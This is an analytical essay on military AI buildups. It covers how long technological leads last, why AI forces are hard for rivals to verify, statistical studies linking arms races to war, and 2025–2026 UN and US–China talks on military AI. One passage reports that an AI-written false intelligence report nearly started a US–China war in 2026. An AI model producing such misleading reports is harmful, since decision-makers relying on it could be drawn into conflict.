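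Legislatures, courts and allies can restrain a government's use of force only if they are willing to. The United States and Israel have elections and independent courts, yet both have used force to control others. Congress authorised the Iraq war in 2002 despite French and German objections. Dependence on an ally has restrained governments more directly, as when Ukraine briefly paused its attacks on Russian refineries under American pressure. Israel also relies heavily on American weapons, but Washington mostly chose not to use that influence.

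### What decides how long a lead lasts

| Lead | Rough length | What rivals had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fibre-optic drones | 10 months | Buy cable and build similar drones |
| Best American AI models | Six to nine months, renewed with each model | Train or distil a similar model |
| Atomic bomb | Four years | Build an industry to make the explosive |
| American precision strike | About 20 years | Link sensors, aircraft and trained staff, or find a cheap way to threaten bases |

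Rivals copied single products quickly but whole systems slowly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains this pattern using electricity, which it treats as a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has many different uses, and brings most of its benefits when people change other things to suit it. For example, factory owners saved little energy by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

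Electricity also took many decades to spread through all branches of the armed forces, which used it for radio, searchlights, submarine engines and aiming guns. It made civilian factories more productive too, so a country could make more weapons of every kind.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that countries with strong civilian industries in a technology gain the most from it. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too small to build on this. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. To check whether Russia was slow with all new weapons, Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a narrower technology. The comparison is still limited because it involves only two countries, and Russia went through a world war, a revolution and a civil war between 1910 and 1930.

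Ding and Dafoe's argument conflicts with the common view, which Scharre shares, that commercial technology spreads quickly and so narrows military gaps. Both can be right, since a rival can copy a model in months but need many years to reorganise its army around it. Ding and Dafoe's theory does not clearly favour either the United States, which leads in computing power and models, or China, which leads in factories and small drones. Black adds that talent, data and the quality of regulation will also help decide who is competitive.

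Production rate can matter more than a head start. Suppose one country has a million drones today and builds 4 million a year, and its rival starts from nothing a year from now. If neither side loses any drones, a rival that builds 8 million a year catches up two years and three months from now. A rival that builds 5 million a year catches up six years from now, and one that builds 4 million never does.

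The way an army fights also affects how much advantage a technological lead gives. Biddle found that opponents in land wars were on average less than three years apart in technology, which seems too small a gap to explain victories as one-sided as the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that since 1918 armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and letting small units act on their own. Armies that cannot do this suffer more each time weapons improve, while the results between armies that can have changed surprisingly little. An American lead in AI might therefore give a large and lasting advantage against a badly trained army, but a much smaller one against a well-trained army.

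### Why rivals cannot easily read an AI force

Jervis thought the security dilemma would ease if rivals could tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Inspectors have told weapons apart even when they looked alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how inspectors distinguished the two by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The readings differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

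Inspectors cannot measure software in this way. A program that recognises vehicles in drone video can help to stop an invading tank column, or help an invader to find the defender's guns. Copies cost almost nothing, so inspectors who find ten cannot tell how many exist. Even if inspectors confirmed that 10,000 drones would attack only after a person approved each target, the owner could remove that step the next day with a software update. Converting 10,000 short-range missiles into long-range ones would take years, and satellites would probably detect the work.

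Full access to the software would not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for predicting what a neural network will do by studying its internal parts do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

Outsiders can still observe much about the forces that use the software. Range is probably the most useful clue because it depends on fuel and batteries, which a software update cannot change. An interceptor drone that flies for 15 minutes cannot reach a capital 500 km away.

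Small weapons are hard to count. If a boxed drone takes up 13.5 litres, a million would fit in about 200 large shipping containers. Landing ships, tanker aircraft and bridging equipment are much easier to find, and a state needs them to send an army abroad. Satellites can also spot large data centres by their size and power supply, but they can't show what the centres are computing.

Military textbooks explain how officers expect to fight, but governments may publish them partly to impress rivals. Exercises are better evidence, because a force that has never practised crossing a sea will probably do it badly. Most of these clues concern equipment and training, so an analyst who wants to know whether China plans to invade Taiwan will learn more from its landing ships than from its AI.

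### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have tested the effect of arms races statistically, using lists of disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force. They compare how often disputes became wars with and without a preceding arms race. In 1979 Michael Wallace found an extremely strong link between arms races and disputes becoming wars, which started a long argument. Paul Diehl, who could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, found a much weaker link in 1983. Part of the difference arose because Wallace had counted many pairs of countries in the world wars as separate cases.

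| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) paired different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes, and found a link between arms races and war in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In the version shown above, 31 of 257 disputes between major states became wars, and 53 of the disputes followed an arms race. If arms races made no difference, about 6.4 of those 53 disputes would have become wars (53 × 31/257), but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 times.

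Because these studies begin with disputes, they miss any arms race that frightened both sides into keeping the peace. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and it found no evidence of deterrence.

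In Sample's table, 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. States that expect to fight also tend to arm, so hostility may cause some of the arms races that precede wars. Most of the data also predate nuclear weapons.

In a later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample found that when both sides build up, escalation becomes more likely between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. This is consistent with the United States invading Iraq without an arms race between them. She also found that disputes over territory are much more likely to escalate than others. A dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan would involve two major states, a mutual buildup and territory.

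### International talks at the end of 2026

| Date | Vote or agreement | Result | Who voted against or did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three others |
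| February 2026 | Declaration at a summit on responsible military AI | 35 of 85 states signed | United States and China, among others |
| October 2026 | UN committee resolution on negotiating rules for autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the December counts, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the October vote, and *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the February summit. None of these texts is binding.

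The United States has moved away from such agreements. In 2023 it published a declaration on responsible military AI, which Britain, Japan, South Korea and all the EU states signed, and in 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it opposed a similar resolution in 2025, saying the text risked a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the UN's first meeting on military AI, in June 2026, and that Russia rejected any binding measure.

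The most ambitious talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report by consensus after three years of work, as its chair told the United Nations (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to begin negotiating rules.

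The proposal failed at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) reported that about 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" but left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

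American and Chinese officials also talk directly. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in 2026.

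The dialogue and incident channel that followed in September have no means of verification or enforcement, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). The article compares them with the 1963 hotline, which the United States used to prevent miscalculations during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Something similar is already needed. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

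Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him and a vaguer Chinese account, which says only that AI should remain under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included the agreement.

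Each government could therefore interpret it differently. To prevent this, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had called in September for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", as The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wanted a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems.

These measures could stop an accident from turning into a war, but they put no limit on either country's forces. The United States, Russia and Israel have all used force to control others, but the votes against UN texts are weak evidence of imperial aims because any state with a military lead has reason to resist limits on that lead, whatever its plans.

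### Two programmes compared

A country can state how many interceptor drones would be enough for its defense. Suppose a rival can launch 500 attack drones a night, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping one. If the defender sends three interceptors at each drone, each drone has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of getting through, so about 13 of the 500 would. Thirty such nights would take 45,000 interceptors, or about $90 million at the Ukrainian price of $2,000 each. Jamming could make many interceptors fail at once, so a careful planner would want more. But the number needed still depends on the rival's stock, and it falls if the rival disarms.

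The short range of the interceptors also lets a rival see that they cannot attack its cities. The other conditions offer less assurance. Russia could use such drones to protect troops occupying Ukrainian land, which would help maintain an imperial buildup.

A theatre-wide targeting system such as Maven, which searches a whole region for targets, has no natural limit on its growth, because every extra sensor makes it more useful and there is always more to find. The United States has used Maven against ISIS, in Yemen and against Iran, so its use does not depend on one threat. The same software could find ships on their way to invade Taiwan or the offices of a foreign government. Its reach depends on which weapons its owner connects to it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which those are. Companies earn more as more units use it, and secrecy makes it hard for legislators and courts to find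 its mistakes.

A small country that expects an invasion might need a targeting system more than interceptors, because it has to stop the attacking army. It could make the system less threatening by connecting it only to short-range weapons, limiting the area it searches and letting independent auditors check its errors. Rivals could verify the range of the weapons but would have to take the rest on trust. Israel ran Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, at the same time as the Gospel, which recommends targets, so observers can infer little from a single programme about how a state will use all its systems together.

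### Limits of the comparison

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but there are only eight buildups to compare, so several explanations will fit the cases equally well. Conditions are also easier to recognise once the outcome is clear. Iraq now looks like it was an easy target in 1991, but early that year many American experts predicted far heavier losses than the coalition suffered.

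The United States is the builder in half of the cases. It has weak neighbours, an ocean on either side and allies thousands of kilometres away, so it has unusual reasons to build forces that can fight far from home and unusual freedom to use them. Conditions that seem to matter in general might therefore matter mainly for a country in that position.

Some answers in the table could also change quickly, because the AI cases are unfinished. If China invaded Taiwan, its buildup would become one of the most imperial of the eight, and the invasion would be the hardest test of the defenders' strength. If Ukraine won a secure peace and kept building long-range drones at the wartime rate, its buildup would be harder to call defensive.
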